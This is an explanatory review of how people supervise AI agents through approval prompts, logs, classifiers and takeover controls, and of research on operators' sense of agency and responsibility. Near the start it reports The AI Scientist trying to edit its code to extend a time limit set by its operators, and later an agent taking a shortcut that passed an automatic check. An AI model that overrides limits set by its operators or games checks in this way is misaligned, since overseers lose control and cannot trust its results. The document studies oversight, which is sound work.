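# Human supervision interfaces for AI agents that take real-world actions

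## What does a person supervising an AI agent see and do?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools or machines. It may respond to a request by running a program, filling in a web form, deleting a file or turning a steering wheel, whereas a chatbot responds with text. The operator is the person who instructs the agent, approves what it proposes, monitors it or stops it. The supervision interface is the set of displays and controls that connect the operator to the agent, such as a text box, a plan with an approve button, a scrolling log, a warning chime or a brake pedal.

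Agents need supervision because they fail in ordinary ways. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, traces many failures to gaps between what a person asks for, what the agent plans and what it then does. One example is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded the time limit set by its operators, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the finished result might have missed this.

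The usual remedy is a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's output or makes decisions as it operates. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's operator has two jobs at once, because the person who wants the task finished must also notice when it should not go ahead. How well people do both depends a good deal on what the screen shows them and what it requires them to do.

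### One task, from instruction to result

In this invented example, someone who is moving house wants quotes from three removal firms. The controls come from the documentation of several real products.

The operator starts by typing an instruction. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a remote browser that an agent controls, advises people to name the website, the item or service, any constraints and the outcome they want. A vague instruction such as "Get me some quotes" leaves the agent to choose the firms, the date and how much personal information to hand over. Passi and Singh call this work "steering", a term that also covers everything else the operator settles before the agent runs, such as a spending limit on computing time or a list of actions that need permission.

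Some of those limits hold without anyone's attention. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can technically do. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop for permission, and its effectiveness depends on how well the person answering judges each request.

The agent may then present a plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that in the classic version of the company's browser agent, the operator sees which websites the agent will use and what approach it will follow, and can approve the plan or click "Make changes" and ask for another. Our operator might notice that the plan includes a comparison site that passes contact details to dozens of companies. The agent described in Mistral's *Safety and approvals* instead begins work immediately, without first asking the operator to approve a plan, and shows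 a live checklist of steps.

The agent then reaches the first firm's form and needs to enter a home address. An approval prompt appears, which halts the agent until the operator allows or refuses the proposed action. Anthropic requires explicit permission for entering potentially sensitive information, whichever mode the operator has chosen. Its newer side panel offers three answers to an ordinary request: allow everything on this website, allow this once, or deny. Choosing the first also approves later actions that the operator has not seen, although downloads and other sensitive steps still bring up a prompt. OpenAI tells operators to check the website, the intended recipient, the details of the service, any price, and the action itself before they confirm anything consequential.

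Developers block some actions outright instead of asking the supervisor to approve them. Anthropic bars its browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, and OpenAI launched its cloud browser without the ability to sign in or pay.

Between prompts, the operator can watch a checklist, a log or a dashboard, though reading one properly may take a while. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

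If something looks wrong, the operator can stop the agent or take over and do a step by hand. Mistral provides a stop button, a black square, after which the operator can redirect the work with a new message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, recommended a takeover mode for sensitive inputs, so that people did not have to type passwords into the chat. Stopping the agent prevents its next action but does not undo earlier ones, such as sending a form.

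Finally the agent returns its result, in this case a list of quotes, and the operator decides whether to rely on it.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The removal task mixes several kinds of supervision. Real products tend to rely mainly on one kind, and the kinds differ in when the operator decides.

In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands on the computer or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The person must approve each one before it goes ahead, so a careful operator can prevent an error but is interrupted very often.

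Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode. In this mode a second AI model, called a classifier, rather than the operator, reviews each action and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. The company reported that operators approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. It took the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the drift towards approving requests without examining them, although most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

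Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the Model Y owner's manual, describes a system that the driver monitors and can override. There is no time to ask the driver for confirmation, so the software steers, brakes and changes lanes without it while the driver watches the road. A blue steering-wheel icon on the touchscreen shows that the system is active. The screen also shows the vehicles and pedestrians the system has detected, though Tesla warns that this picture may leave things out. The driver can cancel by pressing the brake or a button on the steering wheel, or by steering. If the software cannot steer, a chime sounds, a message appears, and the driver has to take the wheel immediately.

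Unlike Claude Code in Manual mode, which stops when the programmer does not respond, a Tesla keeps driving when the driver is inattentive. Tesla therefore uses a cabin camera to track the driver's attention, and warnings escalate if the driver keeps looking away. After enough ignored warnings, the system switches off for the rest of the trip. If the driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

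Software teams often prefer to review an agent's work afterwards. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a coding agent that works alone in the background for up to 59 minutes, in its own temporary environment. It can then offer the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that people read before merging it into the project. The operator can also open session logs to see how the agent produced the result. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) announced that these logs now show, for instance, when the agent copies the project's files and when its firewall starts.

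Late review is tolerable here because the work stays a draft until somebody accepts it. A left turn across traffic takes effect as it happens, and a web form takes effect once the agent sends it, so late review can't prevent a mistake in either.

Even with a draft, the result alone can mislead a reviewer. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the output passed the automatic check even though it was, in the lead researcher's words, "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

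### Framing, feedback and friction

In the earlier example, the agent has filled in the removal firm's form and stopped before sending it. The interface designer now has some choices to make.

Framing is how the interface describes or depicts an action. For example, a prompt could read "Complete step 4 of 6" or "Send your home address and moving date to this firm". The click does the same thing in both cases, but the operator can tell only from the second wording that it will share personal information.

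Feedback is what the interface shows about an action's expected effect beforehand and its actual effect afterwards. Before the agent sends a quote request, the interface might show the completed form and the recipient, and afterwards it might show the firm's confirmation page. Wrong feedback can cause further mistakes. OpenAI lists a known fault in which the final screenshot sometimes appears blank even though the task succeeded, and advises people to check the linked source or result before trying again. An operator who trusted the blank image could easily request the same quote twice.

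Friction is effort or delay that a designer deliberately adds before an operator can act. An approval prompt is one example. A Send button could also stay inactive until the operator retypes the firm's name. Friction can be physical too. By default, a driver who starts Tesla's system from Park must briefly press the brake pedal to confirm.

Product designers usually regard friction as a defect, and Mistral urges customers to treat its agent's clarifying questions as "a feature, not friction". Passi and Singh argue instead that oversight depends on deliberate points of friction where people can inspect or halt what the agent is doing. They concede that the hard part is deciding where to put them, since too many will overwhelm the operator.

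### Feeling in control, feeling responsible and preventing harm

Whether any of these choices works depends on what it is supposed to improve. There are at least three possible goals, and product documentation tends not to distinguish between them.

The first is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews the psychology and divides this sense into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is immediate and unreflective. Researchers usually measure it indirectly, often through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. The judgement of agency is a person's considered view, after the event, of whether they caused it. The two can differ, so our operator may click Send with no particular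 feeling of having done anything and still say, if asked, that they sent the message.

Felt responsibility is how far operators consider themselves morally answerable for an outcome. It differs from legal liability, which courts and contracts settle, and from being told that one is responsible. For example, Tesla tells its customers, "You are driving Model Y at all times," which includes times when the car is steering. This assigns responsibility to drivers, but whether they feel it is an empirical question.

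The third candidate is whether operators prevent harm. The main hazard here is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, an operator may know that one of the removal firms closed last year but still approve the request to it because the agent put it on the list.

A test of how well operators prevent harm should report both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals they approve, and the share of good proposals they refuse. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and five are harmful. An operator who approves all of them makes the right decision 95 times but prevents no harm, while one who refuses all of them prevents the harm but makes the agent useless.

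Published figures often show how many dangerous commands were stopped but not how many safe ones were refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so about 86% approved it. The company's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. The announcement does not give the number of safe commands that the testers or the classifier refused, or report whether the testers felt they had caused or were answerable for anything.

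The three outcomes may not rise and fall together, so measuring one may not be enough. Limerick and colleagues review a 2008 experiment by Moore and Haggard in which an action produced its effect either often or rarely. When the effect was very likely, participants showed intentional binding even when the effect did not occur. The reviewers infer that a more reliable way of giving a computer commands will strengthen the sense of agency. But Passi and Singh warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent and miss the rare failure. The two claims come from quite different settings, so combining them is speculative, but they suggest that making a product more dependable could leave operators feeling more in control while they catch a smaller share of its errors.

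Feeling responsible also does not make an operator able to prevent harm. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm, such as an operator who must answer for an agent's work but cannot make sense of its log in time. That operator may feel as responsible as the designer intended. When a sandbox or a classifier blocks a dangerous command before any prompt appears, the harm is prevented even though the operator never saw the command and has nothing to feel responsible for.

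## Do people feel they caused what a machine did on their instruction?

Asking people whether they caused an event measures only their judgement of agency, because they have to reflect to answer. To study the feeling of agency, psychologists usually use intentional binding.

### How a time estimate becomes a measure of feeling

Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras of University College London first reported intentional binding in 2002. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round about every two and a half seconds. They press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In separate blocks, they report where the hand was when they heard a tone they did not cause. Then the key press causes the tone, and the researchers check whether the reported times shift from these baselines.

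*Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) gives the 2002 figures for a tone that came 250 milliseconds after the press. Compared with the baselines, people judged the press to be 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the perceived gap shrank to 189 ms. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, people judged the twitch to be 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived gap grew to 308 ms. Because the gap shrank only when people had acted themselves, researchers came to treat the shrinking as a sign of the feeling of agency.

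In most experiments with machines, participants estimate how long the interval lasted instead of reading times off a clock. In an invented trial, someone presses a key, a light comes on 400 ms later, and they estimate the interval at 350 ms. The error is 350 − 400 = −50 ms, and the minus sign means the interval seemed shorter than it was.

The researcher can't conclude much from that −50 ms yet. People are bad at this task, so the researcher has to average many trials. People may also underestimate intervals that they only watch, so the researcher needs a second condition to tell how much of the error is related to agency. Suppose the same person sees the key go down by itself, with the light again 400 ms later, and guesses 390 ms. The error is now −10 ms. The binding that the researcher attributes to acting is the difference between the two errors, 40 ms.

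### When the machine takes over more of the task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tried the method on a task closer to supervision. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, watched an aircraft follow a planned route on a screen. Now and then another aircraft blocked the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A message reported whether the conflict was resolved 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the button press, and participants estimated the delay.

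The researchers varied how much the autopilot did. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose the heading, entered it and engaged it. At the next level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also entered it, so participants only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest level the computer did everything and participants watched.

The estimates grew longer with each step up in automation. After each block of nine trials, participants also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and these ratings fell with each step. In the first three conditions, people pressed the same button and judged the same interval, so the press can't explain the differences. The conditions differed in how much of the deciding people had done beforehand. The third is close to an approval prompt, since the machine has decided and prepared everything and the person clicks.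 The fully automatic condition is a weaker comparison, because nobody pressed anything and participants timed the delay from a green light and a sound.

Within each person, the estimates and the ratings had an average correlation of −0.84, which Berberian and colleagues take as support for binding as a measure of agency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only four levels of automation, and two measures that both shift steadily across four points are almost guaranteed to correlate strongly.

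Automation made no reliable difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 ms. This is awkward because earlier laboratory studies had found binding at even shorter delays. The researchers suggest that binding occurs in a "window of opportunity" that depends on the delays people are used to in a given task. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and the study had only thirteen participants.

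In an earlier study, described in their review, the same group relied only on asking participants how much control they felt. Participants played a game in which they steered a semi-automatic robot around obstacles. Their ratings depended on how much authority they had over the robot and on how well the task went. Slowing the robot's response from 400 to 1,000 ms made no difference, and neither did displaying the automation's planned actions. Because performance affected the ratings, an operator may report being in control only because the agent has recently done well.

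Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested the effect of the prompt alone in an online study of 180 people, split into three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they chose, the second pressed it after the computer alerted them, and for the third the computer triggered the event. A tone followed between 1,250 and 2,250 ms later, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice. The average error was −29 ms for people who acted unprompted, +31 ms for those who answered an alert and +84 ms for those who did nothing. The alert alone therefore moved the average error about halfway towards that of the computer-triggered group, even though people still pressed the key themselves. Individual estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of around 400 ms.

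While they did this, participants held either two or eight letters in memory. The extra load had an effect only in the alerted group, where it raised the average error from 2 ms to 61 ms. In a companion experiment with delays of 500 to 1,500 ms, *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), the same researchers found the most binding when both automation and mental workload were low. If this carries over to real work, people who answer an agent's prompts while busy with something else may feel less strongly that they caused the actions they approve.

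Zanatto and colleagues recommend that a system give its instructions about two seconds before the person has to act. Their data do not support such a precise figure, because the researchers varied the delay between the key press and the tone and did not compare different amounts of warning.

### Giving the order to another person

In all these tasks the human and the machine shared a single action. But when a person instructs an agent, the person acts first, and the agent then does something that affects the world. The person might feel they caused the agent to act without feeling they caused the effect.

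Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, set up this chain with two people at one desk. A "leader" pressed a key whenever they chose, and 100 to 600 ms later a tone signaled the "follower" to press a second key as fast as possible. Both people estimated the same intervals, and they learned only at the end of each trial which of them had to report an estimate.

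Binding here means that the leader's estimate of an interval is shorter than the follower's. In the first experiment, with 28 participants, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval from the leader's press to the tone. Their estimates were also shorter for the interval from the tone to the follower's press, as if the follower's action were an effect of their own. The effects were small, and each difference on its own only just passed a one-sided test.

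In the second experiment, the follower's press now produced a second tone, which represented the outcome of a request, such as a window being open after someone asks for it to be opened. In data from 23 people, the leaders' estimates were again shorter for the first two intervals. For the last interval, from the follower's press to the final tone, leaders' and followers' estimates did not differ.

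Pfister and colleagues conclude that neither person showed signs of compressing that last interval. They suggest that leaders' knowledge that the follower had caused the tone may have cancelled the effect, or that the tone may have come too long after the leader's press or with too many events in between. They also warn that the design favoured leaders, because leaders chose when to act and followers had to react. Someone who answers a prompt is closer to the follower in this respect, even though they are nominally in charge.

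### Giving the order to a computer

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, a preprint dated 6 October, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the follower with a computer. They ran both experiments online. A program can't convincingly press a button, so their computer spoke in an obviously synthetic voice instead.

The first experiment had 36 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 35 of them. In each trial, the participant pressed a key, a beep sounded, the computer said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. The three intervals between these events each lasted between 200 and 700 ms. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Everyone completed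 120 trials and estimated one of the three intervals in each.

On the researchers' adjusted measure, people judged the interval from their key press to the beep as shorter than it was. Their error was close to zero for the interval from the beep to the voice, and they judged the interval from the voice to the moving square as longer than it was. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference to these judgments.

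The researchers criticized their own design because the beep was an artificial go-between, whereas a real computer responds to the user directly, and because participants had no reason to care where a square went. So the second experiment removed the beep and turned the task into a small game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. Participants pressed an arrow key to choose the side, or the space bar to leave it to chance. The computer then said "left" or "right" and the ghost moved.

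Fifty people took part, and the analysis covered 47. Their adjusted error averaged −42 ms for the interval from the key press to the computer's voice, a clear sign of compression. For the interval from the voice to the ghost's movement, it averaged +31 ms, not significantly different from zero (p = .059, just over the usual cut-off of .05). Again, it made no difference whether people had chosen the direction.

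After every 18 trials, the researchers also asked participants directly how far they had caused the ghost to move, on a scale from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). People who had picked the direction mostly said they had caused the movement, while those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not, whether the ghost won or lost points.

Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel they caused the computer's response but do not feel they caused the final outcome. They also conclude that people will judge that they caused the outcome if their command was specific and the outcome mattered. Designers who want people to take responsibility should therefore get them to reflect, perhaps by adding friction, rather than rely on the feeling.

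### Was the feeling really missing?

The conclusion about the outcome depends on what zero means in these figures. In both studies, the length of an interval strongly affected the error in people's estimates, and people tended to underestimate longer intervals more. To remove this effect, Didion and colleagues, following Pfister's group, fitted a line that predicts the error from the interval's length. They then analysed the residuals, the parts of each error that the line did not predict.

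Residuals from an ordinary fitted line average zero across the data, so a score of zero means that the error was typical for an interval of that length in that experiment, not that the estimate was accurate. In the invented trial, the interval was 400 ms and the person guessed 350 ms, an error of −50 ms. If the typical error at that length is −60 ms, the residual is +10 ms. The person felt the interval as shorter than it was, but the analysis counts their estimate as long.

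The second experiment had only two intervals, so a clearly negative score for one made a positive score for the other almost certain. Scores of −42 and +31 are roughly what we would expect if people had compressed both intervals, but the first one more. The three intervals of the first experiment likewise came out negative, near zero and positive. Didion and colleagues do not raise this problem, but they report that the unadjusted errors in the first experiment gave a similar pattern. This supports the order of the intervals but does not show where true zero lies.

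The result that narrowly missed significance (p = .059) leans towards an interval that felt too long, so it doesn't hint at binding that a larger sample would have confirmed. The published mean and spread imply a plausible range from about −1 to +62 ms, which leaves almost no room for compression relative to the sample's typical error. The problem is using that typical error as the baseline.

The data show a large, consistent difference between the two intervals, but the intervals differ in several ways at once. The first runs from a key press to a spoken word, and the second from a spoken word to something moving on a screen. No group simply watched the ghost, so it is unknown how long the second interval would seem to someone with no part in the game. Pfister's experiment handled this better, because leader and follower judged the same events. But the lack of a difference in the last interval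 could mean either that neither person felt any agency over the final tone or that both felt the same amount.

Neither team asked participants to judge the full interval between their own press and the final outcome, which would be the most direct test. Participants in the ghost game judged the time between the computer's voice and the ghost's movement. A person could well feel that they moved the ghost without perceiving those two events as especially close together in time.

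The ghost game does not establish that people lack a feeling of agency over what a computer does for them, though the claim is plausible and fits the results with human followers. The ratings are more reliable because they involve no residuals and no zero.

In the general condition, people mostly denied that they had caused the ghost to move, even though it would have stayed where it was if nobody had pressed the space bar. Presumably they took the question to be about the direction, which the computer had chosen. An operator who gives an agent a loose instruction and lets it decide the details is in much the same position, and might deny having caused those details just as readily.

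The ratings don't show how people would judge a specific command that turned out badly, which is the case that matters most for supervision. When participants could choose, they went for the points in 99.23% of trials, and the researchers excluded the rest. The questionnaire also covered causing the movement but not being answerable for it, and neither experiment included any friction. The design advice may be right, but it goes well beyond what Didion and colleagues tested.

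### When feeling and judgement come apart

The two measures also diverged in other experiments, in both directions. Pfister and colleagues describe a study by Obhi and Hall in which two people pressed one space bar together to make a tone. Both showed binding, but only the one who started the press reported being responsible for the tone. Didion and colleagues describe a follow-up in which a computer replaced one partner. The binding found between human partners did not appear, yet participants claimed agency when they were told that they had caused the tone.

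In the aircraft task the two measures rose and fell together, probably because both followed real control, which changed a good deal from one level to the next. They seem to diverge when it is unclear who did what, as is often the case when someone works with an agent. A judgement is easy to influence because it can draw on what people know, what they have been told and how well things went. A designer who shows that operators say "I did that" has therefore shown what they believe, which may be mistaken.

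### Does binding measure agency at all?

Some psychologists think the time estimates have little to do with agency. In the classic experiments, the voluntary press was also the obvious cause of the tone. Perhaps people judge any two events to be closer in time when they think one caused the other, whether or not the cause was a person. Buehner's *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012) reports that mechanical causes produce this binding too, not only intentional actions.

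*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) tested binding in virtual reality. Co-author Anil Seth describes the experiment in a NeuroBanter blog post of the same title (2019). Volunteers either pressed a virtual button, saw it go down by itself, or kept still while a virtual hand in the place of their own pressed it and they felt a tap on the finger. A tone followed each time. Volunteers estimated a shorter delay before the tone when the virtual hand pressed the button than when it went down by itself, and their estimates were just as short as when they pressed it themselves. In a follow-up, though, people reported more agency when they had really pressed the button, even though binding, the supposed measure of agency, had not differed. Seth concludes that nobody can infer a sense of agency from binding alone without controlling for what people see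 and touch.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, disagree. They suspected that Suzuki's experiment had hidden a real difference because its participants drifted towards middling answers, as people tend to when short and long intervals arrive in random order. So they ran a similar experiment with 26 people and presented each interval length separately. The average estimate was 271 ms when people pressed the button, 308 ms when it moved by itself and 335 ms when a virtual hand pressed it for them. They then went back to the random order, expecting the difference between real and virtual presses to shrink. Real presses still produced more compression, and a direct replication of Suzuki's experiment did not reproduce the original result either. These findings strengthen their case for intention, but they also mean that drift towards the middle can't fully explain why the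 two laboratories' results differ.

Researchers still disagree about whether intention contributes to binding. Earlier work had mixed intention up with other possible causes, so *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) compared three kinds of triggering event within one study and found no evidence that intention contributes. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* reviews the earlier evidence and calls the effect of intention "rather small" where researchers found one at all. However, Wiesing and Zimmermann found a difference of 64 ms between real and virtual presses, which is not small on estimates of around 300 ms. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* sets out a middle position, in which a causal link is enough to produce binding and acting on purpose may increase it in adults, although studies conflict on whether it does.

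Something like the middle position seems the safest reading for now. Under it, Berberian's result is still mostly informative, but the ghost game's is less so. If binding tracks perceived causation, Berberian's participants saw their button press as less closely tied to the outcome once the autopilot had chosen the heading, and their ratings fell too. In the ghost game, the computer's voice did cause the ghost to move, so a purely causal account predicts some binding even for a bystander. If there really was none, participants may just not have seen a spoken "left" as a cause, and the result would not show whether they felt in charge.

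Collecting the estimates online adds a further doubt. *Method matters*, a study published by Silver, Tatler and colleagues in February 2026, asked some people to state the length of an interval in milliseconds and others to reproduce it with two key presses. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns, depending on the interval's length. The researchers recruited 210 people for their first experiment on Testable, the platform that Didion and colleagues used, but could use only 136 after checking whether they had done the task properly. Didion's group asked for stated lengths and Zanatto's online study asked for reproduced ones, so their millisecond figures should not be compared directly. Didion and colleagues can cite earlier work by Galang and others, who found binding online much as in the laboratory. Silver and colleagues accept that online studies can detect binding, but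 warn that whether it appears may depend on the method and the interval.

An employer also could not use binding to check on a particular operator. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports the usual effect on average in two datasets, but 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other showed a shift in the opposite direction for either the action or its outcome.

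### From half a second to an hour's work

All of this evidence concerns very short events. The review by Berberian and colleagues cites binding over intervals of up to four seconds, which is long for this field. There is no obvious way to extend the method to an agent's hour-long task, because nobody can estimate the length of such a task to within a few dozen milliseconds.

The same review notes that people become less willing to say they caused an effect as the delay grows, which suggests that they would feel very little agency after an hour. But under the "window of opportunity" idea, someone who expects an agent to take an hour might still experience the result as timely. Berberian's group gives the example of rats, which learn most easily to avoid a food that made them ill when the illness follows at the natural pace of digestion. It is unknown whether expected timing has a similar effect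 on people who operate agents.

In the laboratory, each press also had only one effect, which the participant saw at once and could hardly misunderstand. An agent that works for an hour takes many steps, most of them out of sight and some perhaps unforeseen by the operator. Much of the operator's part is letting it continue. The operator may still feel a sense of agency, since Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) found in *Something from nothing* that people can feel a vivid sense of agency over events that follow from a deliberate choice not to act. That requires a choice, though, and an operator who has stopped watching the log is not choosing to let the agent continue.

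For long tasks, researchers can only ask people whether they feel they caused the result, and the ghost game suggests that the answers will depend on how much the operator specified. Someone who typed "Get me some quotes" and finds an hour later that the agent has sent their address to an unfamiliar company may sincerely say that they didn't do that, but probably wouldn't say so if they had named the company. This prediction comes from a game with ten-point prizes and still needs a test with a real agent and a real mistake.

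## When do operators feel responsible, and do they then supervise better?

Players of the ghost game rated only whether they had caused an outcome, but an operator whose agent has broken something may accept that their click caused the damage and still deny blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about responsibility after they had supervised a simulated drone that crashed.

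### One option or six

The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound alerted the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one action. The system was perfectly accurate, so the right action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the system and its developer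 in the same way.

People with one option felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and were less sure they understood it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with four or six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But they planned their sample to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small drop in responsibility between six options and two.

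The one-option group also decided faster and more accurately, but their accuracy was nearly guaranteed because they could select only the right action. With a real system that sometimes greyed out the right action, they would have chosen wrongly whenever it did.

More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six, even though the system had removed four unsuitable actions for them. Perhaps it removed only actions that people would have rejected anyway. None of the restrictions improved accuracy without reducing felt responsibility.

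Participants rarely rejected every action offered. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 such refusals, while the discussion section gives a total of 44. Either figure is under 2% of the 2,800 decisions Faas and colleagues use as their base. The one-option group made 22 of the refusals. Its members were in a similar position to someone answering an approval prompt, except that refusing did not help the drone, so their reluctance to refuse is weak evidence about approval fatigue.

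Faas and colleagues are less clear about whom people blamed instead. They write in their abstract that judgements of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not change between conditions, but in their results they report a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six options (p < .01), and no significant difference for the developer. The study therefore can't support the claim that restricting people's choices leaves their view of the AI's responsibility unchanged.

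The responsibility ratings also have a problem, because the question about "the crash" came only after the tenth round. People with several options had made more wrong choices in earlier rounds, so they may have been thinking of crashes that were their fault. People with one option had few or no such crashes to remember.

If everyone was thinking only of the tenth round, the result is stranger, because no available action would have saved the drone. People with two or more options then felt more responsible for a crash they could not have prevented, presumably because the buttons seemed to give them a choice. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might keep operators feeling responsible by offering "pseudo-choices", options that make no difference. On this reading, their tenth-round result suggests that pseudo-choices would have that effect.

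### The interface as a moral buffer

The interface itself may make people feel less responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves ethically from what they do. She is mainly concerned with weapons and medical systems, where an operator can hurt someone they never meet.

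She argues that the interface puts distance between the operator and the person harmed. She adds that people tend to treat computers as if they had intentions, especially when the automation acts by itself and gives little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. In her account, once operators see the computer as a legitimate authority, they can treat the decision as the computer's. They then feel less accountable and may deliberate less before doing something harmful.

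Cummings illustrates this with APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only as an aid to consultation. But if it keeps giving accurate recommendations, she suggests, overworked staff may come to follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support. She does not report any doctor doing this.

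Cummings did not run an experiment, and the studies she cites support only parts of her argument. She draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which people believed they were giving someone electric shocks, for her point about distance. To support the claim that people tend to blame computers, she cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Interviews like these are evidence of what people think of computers, which may differ from how they act when operating one.

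The drone experiment tests the middle step of the argument more directly. People felt less responsible when the system gave them only one option and so had in effect made the decision. But a moral buffer is supposed to make people feel less responsible than they should, and these people may have judged their responsibility correctly. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) makes this point about systems far more capable than their users, who may correctly feel that they contribute little.

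Testing whether feeling less responsible makes operators supervise less carefully requires a different kind of experiment. In the drone study, the number of options affected both how responsible operators felt and accuracy, so the study can't show whether either influenced the other.

### Does having to answer for a decision make people check it?

An employer can make an operator accountable, but can't directly make them feel responsible. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, relates responsibility to the duty to complete a task and defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Operators who expect to have to explain their decisions might look more closely at what the machine proposes.

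Researchers who study this usually count two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. A commission error happens when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows how common it can be for people to miss events that an automated aid doesn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. In one experiment, 80 students did a simulated flying task, watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that signalled when to respond. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and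 students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This fits Cummings's argument, but it is a correlation. The students also answered the question after the task, so some may have relied on the aid for other reasons and later explained their reliance this way.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tried to change how accountable people were. According to Cummings, they required participants in a computerized flight simulation to justify their strategies and outcomes. Participants under more pressure to justify themselves made fewer omission and commission errors and did better on the task overall. Their better overall performance suggests that they didn't avoid bad advice simply by ignoring all advice, which would probably have made them do worse.

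The same research group did not get this result with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computerized displays, in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found a benefit only in a later analysis, among pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability.

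That could mean that holding people accountable works only if they feel accountable. It could also mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable, so the feeling may not be causing the checking. An experiment can settle this only if it changes how accountable people feel. Pilots may be hard to influence this way because they already answer for their decisions at work, and a researcher's instructions may add little.

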